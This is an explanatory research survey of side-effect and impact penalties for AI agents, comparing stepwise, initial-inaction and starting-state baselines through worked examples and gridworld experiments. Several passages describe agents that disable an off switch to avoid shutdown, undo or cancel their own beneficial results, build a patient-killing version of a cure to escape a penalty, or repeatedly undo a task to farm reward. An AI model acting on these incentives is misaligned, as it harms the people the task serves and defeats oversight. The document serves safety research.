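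## What does comparing one step at a time fix, and what does it lose?

Comparing one step at a time removes the agent's reason to cancel its results later, but also its reason to clean up after itself. The stepwise inaction baseline compares the actual world with one that leaves out only the agent's latest action, so both contain everything the agent changed earlier. The agent is penalized for a change once, when it makes it, and from then on the change is part of the baseline.

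Turner and colleagues explained the idea with a robot that earns a reward for rescuing things people have thrown away by mistake. Under the initial inaction baseline, the robot may collect its reward and then throw a rescued vase away again. Under the stepwise baseline, it is penalized only at the moment of rescue. One step later, the vase would stay safe if the robot did nothing, so leaving it alone adds no penalty, while throwing it away would be a new change with its own penalty.

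In the cancer example, an agent that received the whole penalty when it delivered the cure had no reason to raise the death rate later. The stepwise baseline also removes the reason to do so if the penalty covers effects far enough into the future. Suppose it covers ten years and counts changes in either direction. The agent earns 100 for the cure and immediately loses 50 for the predicted fall in deaths, leaving a score of 50. If it then brings deaths back up, it loses 10 for the disturbance, as before, and another 50 because the default world now has fewer deaths. Its score drops to −10.

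People's responses to the cure also become part of the default. Once the cure exists, recovered patients will move house and hospitals will convert their cancer wards unless someone stops them, so the agent gains nothing by stopping them. But if the agent can predict these responses, they add to the penalty for delivering the cure, and a large enough penalty will lead it to withhold the cure.

The stepwise baseline also has practical advantages. An agent that does nothing gets no penalty, because the two worlds being compared are then identical. As Vika's 2020 post notes, a program can work out the baseline from the previous state alone, without knowing how the agent got there or how long it has been running. Standard learning methods are easier to apply to rewards that don't depend on this history. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses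 the stepwise baseline because inaction brings no penalty and the agent isn't penalized repeatedly for the effects of one action.

### Looking ahead with inaction rollouts

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the penalty at the moment of release compares a vase in the air with one still in the agent's grip. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would have broken with or without the agent's latest action, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

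Designers deal with this by simulating what would happen from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing further. These simulations are called inaction rollouts. The rollout from the actual state, with the vase in the air, ends with a broken vase, while the rollout from the baseline state, in which the agent has not let go, ends with an intact one. This difference adds to the penalty at the step when the agent lets go.

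In the 2019 version of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues built this into the penalty by replacing each value with a rollout value:

RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) × [V_x(s₀) + γ V_x(s₁) + γ² V_x(s₂) + …]

deviation = sum over x of w_x × f(RV_x(b) − RV_x(s))

Here s₀ is the state s, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the agent does nothing further. V_x measures how well the agent could achieve x from a given state, where x is either a state to reach or an auxiliary goal. The rollout value is the average of V_x over s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with later states counting less. The factor 1 − γ makes these weights add up to 1. In the second line, b is the baseline state, w_x is the weight given to x, and f counts either losses alone or both losses and gains.

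Suppose that the vase breaks three steps after the agent lets go, and that until then the agent could still catch it in a net. A task that needs an intact vase is worth 1 while the vase can still be saved and 0 afterwards. With γ at 0.9, the rollout value is 1 if the agent keeps hold of the vase. If the agent lets go, it is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 0.27, so the deviation is about 0.73. Without rollouts the deviation would be 0, because the agent could still save the vase at the moment of release. If there were no net, the vase could not be saved once the agent let go, and the deviation would be above 0 even without rollouts.

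Turner and colleagues give an example in which the gap is much larger. People will switch an agent off unless it disables the switch within its first two steps, and an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the paper's usual discount factor of 0.996, an agent that disables the switch at once could collect 250. If it waits one step and then disables the switch, it could collect 249, so without a rollout the deviation for disabling the switch at once is only 1. With a rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing, it is shut down and collects nothing, so the deviation is 250.

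Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later moment, which is simple to compute. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that this leaves out effects that appear after that moment, so their formula adds up all the effects.

### The open door

Rollouts penalize the agent for a delayed effect before it happens, and Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can remove the agent's reason to prevent the effect. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to leave the house and go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

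Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the shop and a penalty of 4 for the broken vase. To keep the sums simple, the penalty counts only losses involving the vase, and closing the door takes no extra time.

| What happens | State | Stepwise inaction | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the door | Outside, door open, vase whole | −4 | 0 |
| *If it leaves the door open:* the wind blows | Outside, door open, vase broken | 0 | −4 |
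| It reaches the shop | At the shop, vase broken | +10 | +10 |
| **Total, door left open** | | **6** | **6** |
| *If it closes the door instead* | Outside, door closed, vase whole | 0 | 0 |
| It reaches the shop | At the shop, vase whole | +10 | +10 |
| **Total, door closed** | | **6** | **10** |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 4 when it opens the door, because the rollout assumes that it will then stand outside and do nothing. One step later, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not recover that penalty. Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent is compared with one that stayed at home with the vase intact. Closing the door keeps the vase intact and raises the total from 6 to 10.

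If the penalty counted changes in either direction, closing the door would leave the stepwise agent even worse off. Saving a vase that would otherwise break is also a change, so the agent would lose another 4 and finish with 2. And if the vase were worth 12 instead of 4, the stepwise agent wouldn't go to the shop at all, even though it could go and leave the vase unharmed.

Closing the door is offsetting, because it cancels an effect of the agent's own earlier action, but here the owner would want it. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish wanted from unwanted offsetting by whether the effect is part of the objective. Wind in the house is not part of the objective of going to the shop, but an intact vase is the objective of taking the vase off a conveyor belt. Lindner and colleagues instead distinguish the means from the result. Agents should be free to undo things that were only steps towards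 the task, but should leave the consequences of completing it alone. By this test, an agent that has cured cancer should clear the solvents out of its laboratory but not restore the earlier death rate. The stepwise baseline gives it no reason to do either afterwards, while the initial inaction baseline can give it a reason to do both.

In 2019, Krakovna and her co-authors favoured the stepwise baseline for most purposes. The door example led them to recommend the initial inaction baseline in 2020, relying on the task reward to protect the results people want. Lindner and colleagues found both baselines unsatisfactory and called for a new one.

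Lindner and colleagues also questioned rollouts that assume the agent will stop after its current action, because these ignore what it plans to do next, such as landing after a jump. They suggested predicting what the agent would do next under its current policy. An agent that planned to close the door would then predict, when it opened the door, that the vase would stay intact, and it would not be penalized for a broken one.

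### The red light

The 2020 post gives a more serious version of the door example, in which a car must accelerate to reach its destination and then keeps moving by default. A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead, where the light is red for the car. Under the stepwise comparison, the agent is penalized for the pedestrian's predicted death when it accelerates. After that, running the light adds nothing to the penalty, and braking probably would. The initial inaction baseline compares the result with a world in which the car never set off and the pedestrian is alive, so the agent has a reason to stop.

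In the comments, Armstrong took this as evidence that a penalty must account for what things mean, since killing a pedestrian is bad but making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Vika replied that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should give the pedestrian's death more weight than the pigeon's flight.

Another commenter suggested comparing both possible outcomes, braking and driving on, with the present moment, when the pedestrian is still alive. Turner liked the idea but thought it would give an agent strong reasons to avoid shutdown. An agent that is running now and could keep running would incur a large penalty for letting people switch it off.

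### A cure with a delayed harm

Medicine has many effects like the open door. Suppose an agent develops an antibiotic for a deadly infection. As in the cancer example, it receives a reward of 100 on release and a penalty of 50 for the fall in deaths. Careless use of the drug will also breed bacteria that resist an older antibiotic, which doctors need for other infections. This adds a penalty of 30. Soon after the release, the agent could prevent the resistance by changing the dosing rules, with a penalty of 5 for the disturbance. It could also cancel the fall in deaths, with a penalty of 10 for the disturbance. The penalty counts changes in either direction, and there is no discounting.

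| What the agent does | Stepwise inaction | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the drug | 100 − 50 − 30 = 20 | 100 − 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Also prevents resistance | 20 − 5 − 30 = −15 | 100 − 50 − 5 = 45 |
| Also cancels the fall in deaths | −15 − 10 − 50 = −75 | 100 − 5 − 10 = 85 |

The stepwise agent releases the drug and lets resistance spread, because it has already been penalized for the resistance and preventing it would count as a further change. A loss-only measure would remove the extra penalty of 30 for preventing the resistance, but the agent would still lose 5 by acting. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent prevents the resistance but also cancels the fall in deaths, because both are penalized as differences from what would have happened if it had never acted.

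The stepwise baseline also fails to penalize harms that the agent doesn't foresee. If the rollout at release does not include resistance, the agent is not penalized for it then. By the time resistance appears, it is part of the baseline, so the agent is not penalized later either. The initial inaction baseline would penalize the agent once resistance appeared, which would give it a reason to respond. Even a foreseen harm may count for little if it is far off. With γ at 0.9 a year, a lasting harm that begins after twenty years has about 12% of the weight of one that begins immediately.

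### Cancelling within a single action

The stepwise baseline assesses each action separately, but it uses a single comparison for all of that action's effects. The following argument is a deduction from the formula, not a published result.

Suppose the agent can release either a plain cancer cure or a version that kills each patient on the day the cancer would have. The rollout predicts fewer deaths for the plain cure, so the agent scores 100 − 50 = 50. It predicts as many deaths for the lethal version as if the agent had released nothing. If the disturbance from making this version adds a penalty of 10, the agent scores 100 − 10 = 90. An agent that released the plain cure and cancelled its benefit afterwards would score −10. The baseline therefore removes the incentive to cancel later but leaves the incentive to build the cancellation in from the start, which Turner called ex ante offsetting.

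Dividing the work into smaller steps wouldn't necessarily help. While the drug is still in the laboratory, each rollout simulates the agent doing nothing further, so nobody in the rollout ever takes the drug. Adding a lethal ingredient at this stage therefore barely changes the prediction. The only step with a large predicted effect is the release, and by then the drug already contains both the cure and the poison.

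Longer rollouts increase this incentive. On the day of release, the cure has saved hardly anyone, so without a rollout the plain version would incur little penalty for the agent to avoid by choosing the lethal one. A rollout long enough to include drug resistance also includes years of saved lives. The agent gains nothing from choosing the lethal version if the deviation measure ignores the fall in deaths, and it gains less if the measure distinguishes the two versions.

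Planning ahead can also produce desirable offsetting. An agent could fit a spring to the front door before opening it. The rollout would then predict that the door will close by itself and the vase will survive, so the agent would avoid the penalty of 4. Similarly, it could write careful dosing rules before releasing an antibiotic. A stepwise agent has a reason to prevent damage before it acts, but not to repair it afterwards.

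### An agent that limits itself

An agent may also be able to lower its penalty by giving up some of its own abilities. Stuart Armstrong described this for the stepwise baseline in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020). He called an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. Its surroundings can make such an agent give up reward for restrictions it doesn't need.

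In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid earns a reward for standing on a blue button. The penalty uses attainable utility with one auxiliary goal, standing on a red button. The robot earns no reward for the red button, but the direct route to the blue one passes within three squares of it. Each step closer makes the red button easier to reach, which adds to the penalty. A detour stays at least seven squares away from the red button but takes 46 steps instead of 8.

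Armstrong then lets the robot block its own ability to move south for several turns. The robot is penalized once for losing quick access to the red button. It then walks straight to the blue button without further penalty and scores higher than on either of the other routes. It has given up moves it was never going to make, because the penalty depends on what it could do as well as on what it does.

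The post also shows that the same trick works with the starting-state and initial inaction baselines, so the step-by-step comparison can't be the cause. All three cases share a deviation measure based on the agent's own abilities, which lets an agent lower its measured impact by limiting itself while changing the rest of the world just as much. One commenter thought this could sometimes be useful, since an agent might choose to gain power in a narrow, specialized form instead of in general.

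### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is a poor standard of comparison for an agent whose work can't safely stop. In a 2019 example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. If the penalty counts changes in either direction, the agent also gets a large penalty every time it steers, because steering prevents a crash.

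The initial inaction baseline can have the same fault. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent taking over a moving car from a human driver. Naiff and Goel extend the problem to any task in which a sudden interruption does harm. A patient might die, for instance, if the agent running their ventilator did nothing.

Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues think it only needs to filter out effects the agent did not cause, which the initial inaction baseline does better than the stepwise one. On the winding road, for example, the car is moving because the agent has been driving it, so if the agent let go of the wheel, it would have caused the crash.

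One remedy is to replace the "do nothing" default with a safer one, such as "follow the road", but Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2019 that this is hard to define without reference to a particular task. Experts could write a safe policy by hand, though Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. In a comment on the 2020 post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that compares an agent with one that always delegates to a human. Kosoy's proposal compares performance rather than impact, but delegating to a human driver would be a safer default than doing nothing.

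### A limited time window

Naiff and Goel describe a middle ground between the two inaction baselines. The agent chooses a plan for a window of a fixed number of steps, and the penalty compares the result with that of doing nothing for the same period. When the window closes, a new comparison begins from whatever state the agent has reached. The agent may gain by undoing its own effects within a window, but afterward those effects are part of the baseline.

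A window of a few minutes is long enough to include both opening and closing the front door in the same comparison, so the agent gains 4 by closing it. Naiff and Goel accept that the agent may also undo some results people want, since early reversals do less harm than late ones.

The right window length is harder to find for the cancer cure. The cure adds 5 to the agent's penalty each year, while cancelling its benefit adds 10 once. With a one-year window, the agent can avoid at most 5 by cancelling, so it leaves the lower death rate alone. With a three-year window, it can avoid up to 15, so cancelling can reduce its total penalty. But a one-year window would miss a side effect of the drug that took fifteen years to appear.

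A fixed window also lets an agent avoid most of the penalty for a harmful product by releasing it just before the window closes, so that most of the damage falls outside it. A designer could count that damage by adding a rollout at the end of each window. But the rollout would also count the cure's future benefits, so the agent would again have a reason to cancel them before the window closed.

### The three baselines compared

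The starting-state baseline can encourage or discourage unwanted offsetting, depending on the task. It discourages an agent that has saved a vase from putting it back in danger, because the vase was whole at the start. But it can encourage an agent that has cured a disease to bring the death rate back to its old level, since that would move the world closer to its starting state. The table assumes that the agent keeps its task reward whatever happens next, and that the deviation measure registers the effects in question.

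| Baseline | Interference | Unwanted offsetting | Wanted offsetting | Delayed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Encouraged | Encouraged if the task changes the starting state | Encouraged if it restores the starting state | Penalized when they appear, whoever caused them |
| Initial inaction | Not encouraged at the start, but possible once the agent has changed something | Encouraged | Encouraged | Penalized when they appear |
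| Stepwise inaction | Not encouraged | Not encouraged later, but possible within a single action | Not encouraged later, but possible in advance | Missed without rollouts; with them, penalized in advance even if the agent later prevents them |

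## Has offsetting been observed in experiments?

Offsetting has been observed in experiments, but only in small simulated worlds and only in its simplest form. Two research groups built worlds in which an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. With the initial inaction baseline and most deviation measures, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

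### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues reported the fuller set of tests in the 2019 revision of their 2018 paper. They used a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time. A belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. The run lasts 20 steps, so the agent has time left after the rescue, and moving does not reduce its reward. The designers wanted it to move the vase and then stay put.

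The agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each state and updates it after every step. The agent explored less and less over the first 9,000 runs, and for the last 1,000 it always took the action with the highest estimate. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 repetitions with different random seeds. They scored the agent on a scale hidden from it, where 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant that it had put the vase back.

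For each penalty, they tried eight values of λ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best. A score of 0 therefore means that none of the eight values prevented offsetting, just as no λ did in the cancer example.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, so the task gave it no reason to put the vase back. Every penalty with the starting-state or stepwise inaction baseline also did well. With the initial inaction baseline, the result depended on the deviation measure. The discounted versions give an option less weight the more steps it would take to reach, while the undiscounted versions give full weight to any option the agent can reach.

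| Deviation measure, with the initial inaction baseline | Discounted | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Offset | Did not offset |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Offset | Did not offset |
| Relative reachability, any change | Offset | Offset |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Sometimes avoided offsetting | Not tested |
| Attainable utility, any change | Offset | Not tested |

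Krakovna and colleagues left out undiscounted attainable utility because learning did not converge to stable values. They suspected a similar problem caused the mixed result for the loss-only version.

### Why the deviation measure matters

Even a tiny penalty can produce offsetting once the agent has its reward. Suppose the agent would need five steps to put the rescued vase back and let it break. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, the reachability of the broken vase is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. In the comparison world the vase is already broken, so its reachability there is 1. The difference of 0.05 is small compared with the reward of 50, but the agent already has that reward, and it is penalized for the difference at every remaining step until the vase breaks. Breaking the vase also removes every option that requires an intact vase, but this adds nothing to the penalty because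 the comparison world has lost those options too.

Measures that count any change create a stronger incentive to offset. An agent with an intact vase can do things it could not do in the comparison world, where the vase breaks, so the vase's survival adds to the penalty.

An undiscounted measure that counts only losses has neither effect. After saving the vase, the agent can still break it, so it has lost no options. The penalty for the rescue is therefore zero and, as Krakovna and colleagues put it, "there is nothing to offset".

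This explanation extends to some tasks that do close off options. In a world without chance events, an agent can never regain an option it has lost completely, because it can already reach today any state that it could reach from where it will be tomorrow. If a cure has closed off an option completely, the penalty may continue for years, but the agent can't reopen the option and gains nothing by trying. Chance events can reopen an option, but no choice the agent makes will improve its odds on average.

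However, the agent can still offset to keep an option from closing. Suppose the conveyor belt shuts down for good at step 15 and nothing else in the room can break the vase. At first the rescue adds no penalty. But if the vase is still off the belt after step 15, the agent can no longer reach any state with a broken vase, while in the comparison world the vase is broken, so the agent is penalized for the last five steps. It can avoid those penalties by putting the vase back while the belt is still running.

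The same thing happens whenever the description of the world includes dated records. Suppose the agent saves a patient who would have died of cancer in March, and the description includes the date of each death. From April onwards, the agent cannot reach any state in which she died in March. She did die in March in the comparison world, so the agent is penalized permanently from April. It could have avoided the penalty only by killing her in March. No published test has included either variant, but both results follow from the formula. The conveyor-belt agent did not have this problem because a vase broken late counted the same as a vase broken early.

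Undiscounted, loss-only measures have other drawbacks. They ignore every reversible change, however large, so an agent could rearrange all the furniture in a building without penalty if it could put everything back. Krakovna and colleagues also ran a test in which the agent would be switched off before reaching its goal unless it disabled the off switch. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under every loss-only version of relative reachability and attainable utility, but left it alone under the any-change versions.

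Undiscounted unreachability passed that test and the vase test but failed a third, in which a box blocked the agent's way. The agent took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner, where nobody could get it out. With the initial inaction baseline, none of the eight measures passed all four tests in the paper.

### A second version of the test

Turner and colleagues included a vase world called Offset in their 2019 paper. The agent earns 1 unit for rescuing the vase and loses 2 on a hidden score if it then puts the vase back. Most of their agents were planners that had a perfect model of the world and looked nine steps ahead. Their attainable utility agents used 30 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67.

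Turner and colleagues changed one design choice at a time and ran each agent in five worlds. In one world, a pallet moves towards a person, and the agent can interfere by blocking its path. Another has an off switch.

| Agent | Leaves the rescued vase alone | Lets the pallet pass | Leaves the off switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility: stepwise inaction, any change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
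| The same with the initial inaction baseline | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same with the starting-state baseline | Yes | No | No |
| The same counting only losses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability: initial inaction, losses only | No | Yes | No |
| No penalty | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two agents differ only in their baseline, and only the one with the initial inaction baseline put the vase back. This is the clearest evidence that the baseline causes offsetting. The relative reachability agent used discounting, so its failure matches the result from Krakovna and colleagues. The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline, which led agents to disable the off switch in only one of the two sets of tests.

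The planners had perfect models, so their behaviour is close to a calculation of what the formula rewards. The Q-learning agents provide further evidence, because they had to discover by trial and error that putting the vase back increased their reward.

### Interference and the missing test

The sushi world tests for interference. In the 2019 version, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it sometimes knocked the dish off the belt by chance. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility interfered and scored 0. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1 under all the penalties.

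Krakovna and colleagues used the sushi world again in 2020 to test their reward for being able to complete future tasks. This time, interfering meant taking a longer route. When they calculated the reward exactly, the agent interfered once per run without a baseline and never with one. Exact calculation needs too much memory in larger worlds, so they also trained a small neural network to estimate how easily the agent could reach each possible goal. With these estimates, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per run without a baseline and 0.05 times with one, over 50 seeds.

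The baseline made no measurable difference to ordinary side effects. For example, in a world with a vase in the agent's path, the approximate version broke the vase 0.12 times per run with or without a baseline, while an agent with no extra reward broke it every time.

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argued for the initial inaction baseline without testing it for offsetting, but earlier results suggest what a test would have found. They showed that, without chance events, their new reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. An agent penalized with the discounted, loss-only form of relative reachability had scored 0 in the conveyor-belt test with the same baseline. The researchers accepted in an appendix that the agent would have an incentive to put the vase back, but didn't test their proposal to prevent this through the task reward.

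### Later experiments

Later researchers tested impact penalties in larger worlds and on other problems, but these tests could not have revealed offsetting.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a large grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. In one task, the agent earns reward for maintaining grey cells in marked areas and should avoid disturbing green patterns nearby. The penalty was based on attainable utility, with the stepwise baseline and a single auxiliary goal.

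The results varied between tasks. In a world where new cells appeared at random, the penalized agent earned 111% of an unpenalized agent's reward and caused 39% of the side effects. In another task, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. Turner and colleagues also tested an agent penalized for distance from the starting state. In the world with random new cells, that agent usually wandered about and earned nothing, which shows that the starting-state baseline can do very badly when the world changes by itself.

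The side-effect score in SafeLife compares the final green patterns with the patterns that would have developed if the agent had never acted. The task doesn't involve green cells, so this is a sensible way to count accidents, but it can't show whether an agent undid its own results. A similar score applied to a task's intended results would count them as side effects too, such as the survival of patients after an agent cures their cancer.

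In 2022, Turner and colleagues tested their formal account of side effects in two of the five gridworlds from 2019, neither of which was Offset. In one, the agent could push a crate into a corner, and in the other, it could bump into a person.

A 2025 experiment found that a penalty can prevent a benefit. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* based its setting on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earned reward only for reaching a goal quickly. In one layout, an agent without a penalty freed the trapped person in 98.7% of runs, but only because smashing the vat was a shortcut. Adding a side-effect penalty lowered the rate to 0.3%. A further reward for the trapped person's welfare raised it to 99.8%.

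This agent had little reason to reverse a rescue because it used a stepwise baseline. It also could not have done so, because none of its actions could repair a vat or put someone back inside.

In 2026, Overman and Bayati applied a related penalty to language-model agents and kept the rate of violations close to the limits they had set. Their method compares one action at a time, so earlier successes don't build up a penalty for the agent to remove. Direct tests of offsetting still date from the first few years of research on impact penalties. When Marklund and colleagues described work on side effects in November 2026, the examples they cited were from 2017 to 2020.

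### What a vase can and cannot show

Krakovna and colleagues called their gridworlds simplistic, but chose them because undesirable behaviour is harder to isolate in a complex world. A gridworld can show that a particular formula rewards offsetting and that an ordinary learning algorithm will learn to do it, but not how often a large system would offset in practice. A learning agent in a world with billions of states might never come across an action that cancels its results, while a better planner might find many.

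Most gridworlds can't show offsetting because the run ends when the agent reaches its goal, which leaves it no chance to reverse anything. This is true of the 2019 sushi and box tests and of four of the five worlds that Turner and colleagues used. The two conveyor-belt tests are exceptions because the run continues after the rescue.

A vase is also a very limited stand-in for a cure, because rescuing it has no further effects in these worlds. Nobody uses the vase, sells it or notices that it survived, so the only result the agent can cancel is the rescue itself. These experiments are therefore evidence that an agent may undo its task, but they don't test whether it would leave the task done and cancel or hide the consequences.

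The stepwise baseline could pass all the existing tests even if the agent would build the cancellation into the rescue, because the tests don't let the agent choose how to carry out the rescue in a way that would reveal this. A slightly larger gridworld could. Suppose that, after the agent takes the vase off the belt, a person walks across the room to put flowers in it, and the deviation measure registers the flowers. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent could lower its penalty by shutting a door in the person's way, but with the stepwise baseline it would have no reason to shut the door after the rescue. Now suppose the agent could also choose whether to put the vase on an open table or in a cupboard that locks. It would choose the cupboard, because an inaction rollout would predict flowers only if the vase were on the table.

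## Can the task reward protect the effects that were wanted?

The task reward can protect wanted effects, but only those the designer writes into it. In 2020, after the door example, Krakovna proposed keeping the initial inaction baseline but replacing the one-time reward with a state-based reward, which continues for as long as the task remains accomplished. An agent that undoes its task then loses the rest of the reward.

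She reasoned that nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, so the penalty has to cover those things. But a designer has to specify what the agent should achieve anyway, and that includes the results worth keeping. As Vika's 2020 post explains, the penalty applies to all impact, and the reward compensates for whatever impact the task needs.

For the vase on the conveyor belt, the post suggests a reward of 1 at every step while the vase is intact and 0 otherwise. In the earlier calculation, a rescued vase added a difference of 0.05 at each step. If that is the only penalty, the agent gains 1 and loses 0.05λ per step, so it keeps the vase safe when λ is below 20 and never rescues it when λ is above 20. A designer who sets λ too high will see an idle agent, which is easier to notice than one that does its task and then reverses it.

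A continuing reward also removes the agent's incentive to undo the task and repeat it for more reward. Krakovna said on AXRP that in her first version of the vase world, the agent repeatedly pushed the vase off the belt and put it back on, collecting the reward each time. She stopped this by arranging the belt so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back. By 2021, she thought the test mainly exposed a badly designed reward.

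Timing also matters, because a state-based reward works only if, at every moment, the reward still to come outweighs the penalty the agent could avoid by undoing the effect. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, proposed a penalty whose total depends only on the agent's final impact. As Naiff and Goel describe it, moving further from the baseline adds to the penalty at each step, and moving back subtracts from it. Suppose this penalty comes to 3 if the vase is still intact at the end, while the reward is 1 for each step it stays intact. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent would protect the vase until the last step and then break it, giving up a reward of 1 to avoid a penalty of 3.

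### Paying for fewer deaths

In the cure example, a reward of 10 units for each of ten years without the disease protects the cure itself. But the agent still scores 90 if it cancels the fall in deaths and only 50 if it doesn't. The designer could therefore add a reward of 5 units for each year in which fewer people die than in the comparison world.

| What the agent does | Reward for no disease | Reward for fewer deaths | Penalty | Score |
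|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cures the disease | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Cures the disease and cancels the fall in deaths | 100 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

The agent now does better by leaving the death rate alone. The new reward equals the penalty for the fall in deaths, so the result is the same as if the penalty ignored that fall. Any reward above 4 a year would be enough, because cancelling has its own penalty of 10, or 1 for each of the ten years. But the threshold rises with λ, so if the designer doubles λ, the reward for fewer deaths must exceed 8 a year.

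In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the side-effect term the highest weight at which the agent still earned its full task reward (or at least 90% of it, for agents that used estimates). For the cure with the reward for fewer deaths, this rule would cap λ at 1.25 times its original value, because above that the agent would cancel the fall in deaths and lose part of its reward. Without the reward for fewer deaths, the agent would earn its full 100 while cancelling the benefit, so designers following the rule would see no sign of the problem.

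The same is true of every other consequence the designer leaves out of the reward. Suppose the survivors' later retirements and house moves add 2 a year to the penalty, and the agent could prevent them for a one-time penalty of 6. Over ten years it would gain 14 by preventing them, even with the reward for fewer deaths in place.

Daniel Filan put this objection to Krakovna on AXRP, adding that an agent might deliver something that met the specification but that nobody could use. Krakovna agreed that the good consequences were difficult to specify in full and could be hard to separate from side effects. For example, an agent that builds a nuclear power plant should clean up the pollution but let people use the electricity.

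A designer could instead include the wanted effects in the baseline. In *Low impact versus low side effects*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) considered measuring impact from a world with no cancer and no terrible side effects. The fall in deaths would bring the actual world closer to that baseline. But an agent may be unable to reach an ideal world, whereas it can always match a do-nothing baseline by doing nothing. It would have to trade off different ways of falling short of the ideal, and people might not like its choices. In Armstrong's example, the agent controls everyone's brain with metal in their heads, accepts a small penalty for the metal, and makes people behave so that the world matches the ideal in every other respect.

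### Restarting the baseline after a reward

For tasks where a suitable state-based reward isn't feasible, Krakovna proposed keeping the one-time reward but restarting the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent receives it. From then on, the comparison world is the one that would follow if the agent had stopped at that moment. In a comment under the post, she stressed that this world keeps developing. If it stayed frozen at the moment of the reward, it would be a starting-state baseline, with the same incentive to interfere.

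Before the agent receives the reward, it can still gain by cleaning up, such as by closing the front door on its way to the shop. After it receives the reward, the comparison world includes the results of the task, so the agent no longer gains by reversing them.

The antibiotic example shows how this works with a delayed harm. As before, the release earns a reward of 100, the fall in deaths carries a penalty of 50, and resistance carries a penalty of 30. Preventing resistance adds a disturbance of 5, and cancelling the fall in deaths adds a disturbance of 10. The fall in deaths and the resistance both appear only after the release. The scores below follow from the formula; Krakovna did not publish a test of the restarted baseline.

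| What the agent does | Restart without rollouts | Restart with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the drug | 100 | 20 |
| Releases it, then prevents resistance | 65 | −15 |
| Releases it, then cancels the fall in deaths | 40 | −40 |
| Prevents resistance before the release | 95 | 45 |
| Prevents resistance and builds in a way to cancel the fall in deaths, both before the release | 85 | 85 |

Without rollouts, the agent leaves the death rate alone but also lets resistance spread. Both effects are already bound to happen when the baseline restarts, so the agent is never penalized for either. This is why Krakovna said the restart still needs inaction rollouts. With them, the agent is penalized for resistance at the moment of release. It can avoid that penalty by writing careful dosing rules beforehand, which raises its score from 20 to 45.

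However, the rollouts also predict the fall in deaths. If the agent can make a version of the drug that kills the patients it would have saved, it chooses that version, which scores 85. The restart prevents the agent from cancelling its results later, but adding rollouts gives it a reason to build the cancellation in from the start, as it has under the stepwise baseline.

The restarted baseline also requires rewards to be rare, and Krakovna assumed that the agent gets no extra reward for partial progress. If the agent received a reward at every step, the baseline would restart at every step and become the stepwise baseline. A designer therefore can't simply combine the restart with a state-based reward. On AXRP, Krakovna said that resetting the baseline "feels a bit hacky" and that she had no good answer yet.

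### Could a large reward excuse side effects?

Lindner and colleagues objected in 2021 that a state-based reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept harm.

Suppose the designer is unsure how large the penalty for fewer deaths will be, and so sets the reward for them at 30 a year instead of 5. The only way to make the drug poisons a river, which adds 20 a year to the penalty. With the smaller reward, the agent would gain 10 a year from the cure and lose 20 for the river, so it would not make the drug. With the larger reward, it would gain 35 a year from the cure, which is more than the 20 it would lose, so it would make the drug and poison the river.

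The best reply is that the penalty still applies in full to any harm the agent can avoid. If a cleaner process added only 1 a year to the penalty, the agent would choose it at either level of reward. A larger reward only makes the agent willing to accept more unavoidable harm, and it must accept some to do any task that can't be done without harm. The designer should also give a fixed reward for the expected fall in deaths, rather than more for each further life saved. Otherwise, the agent might reduce deaths further in ways nobody asked for, such as keeping people from driving.

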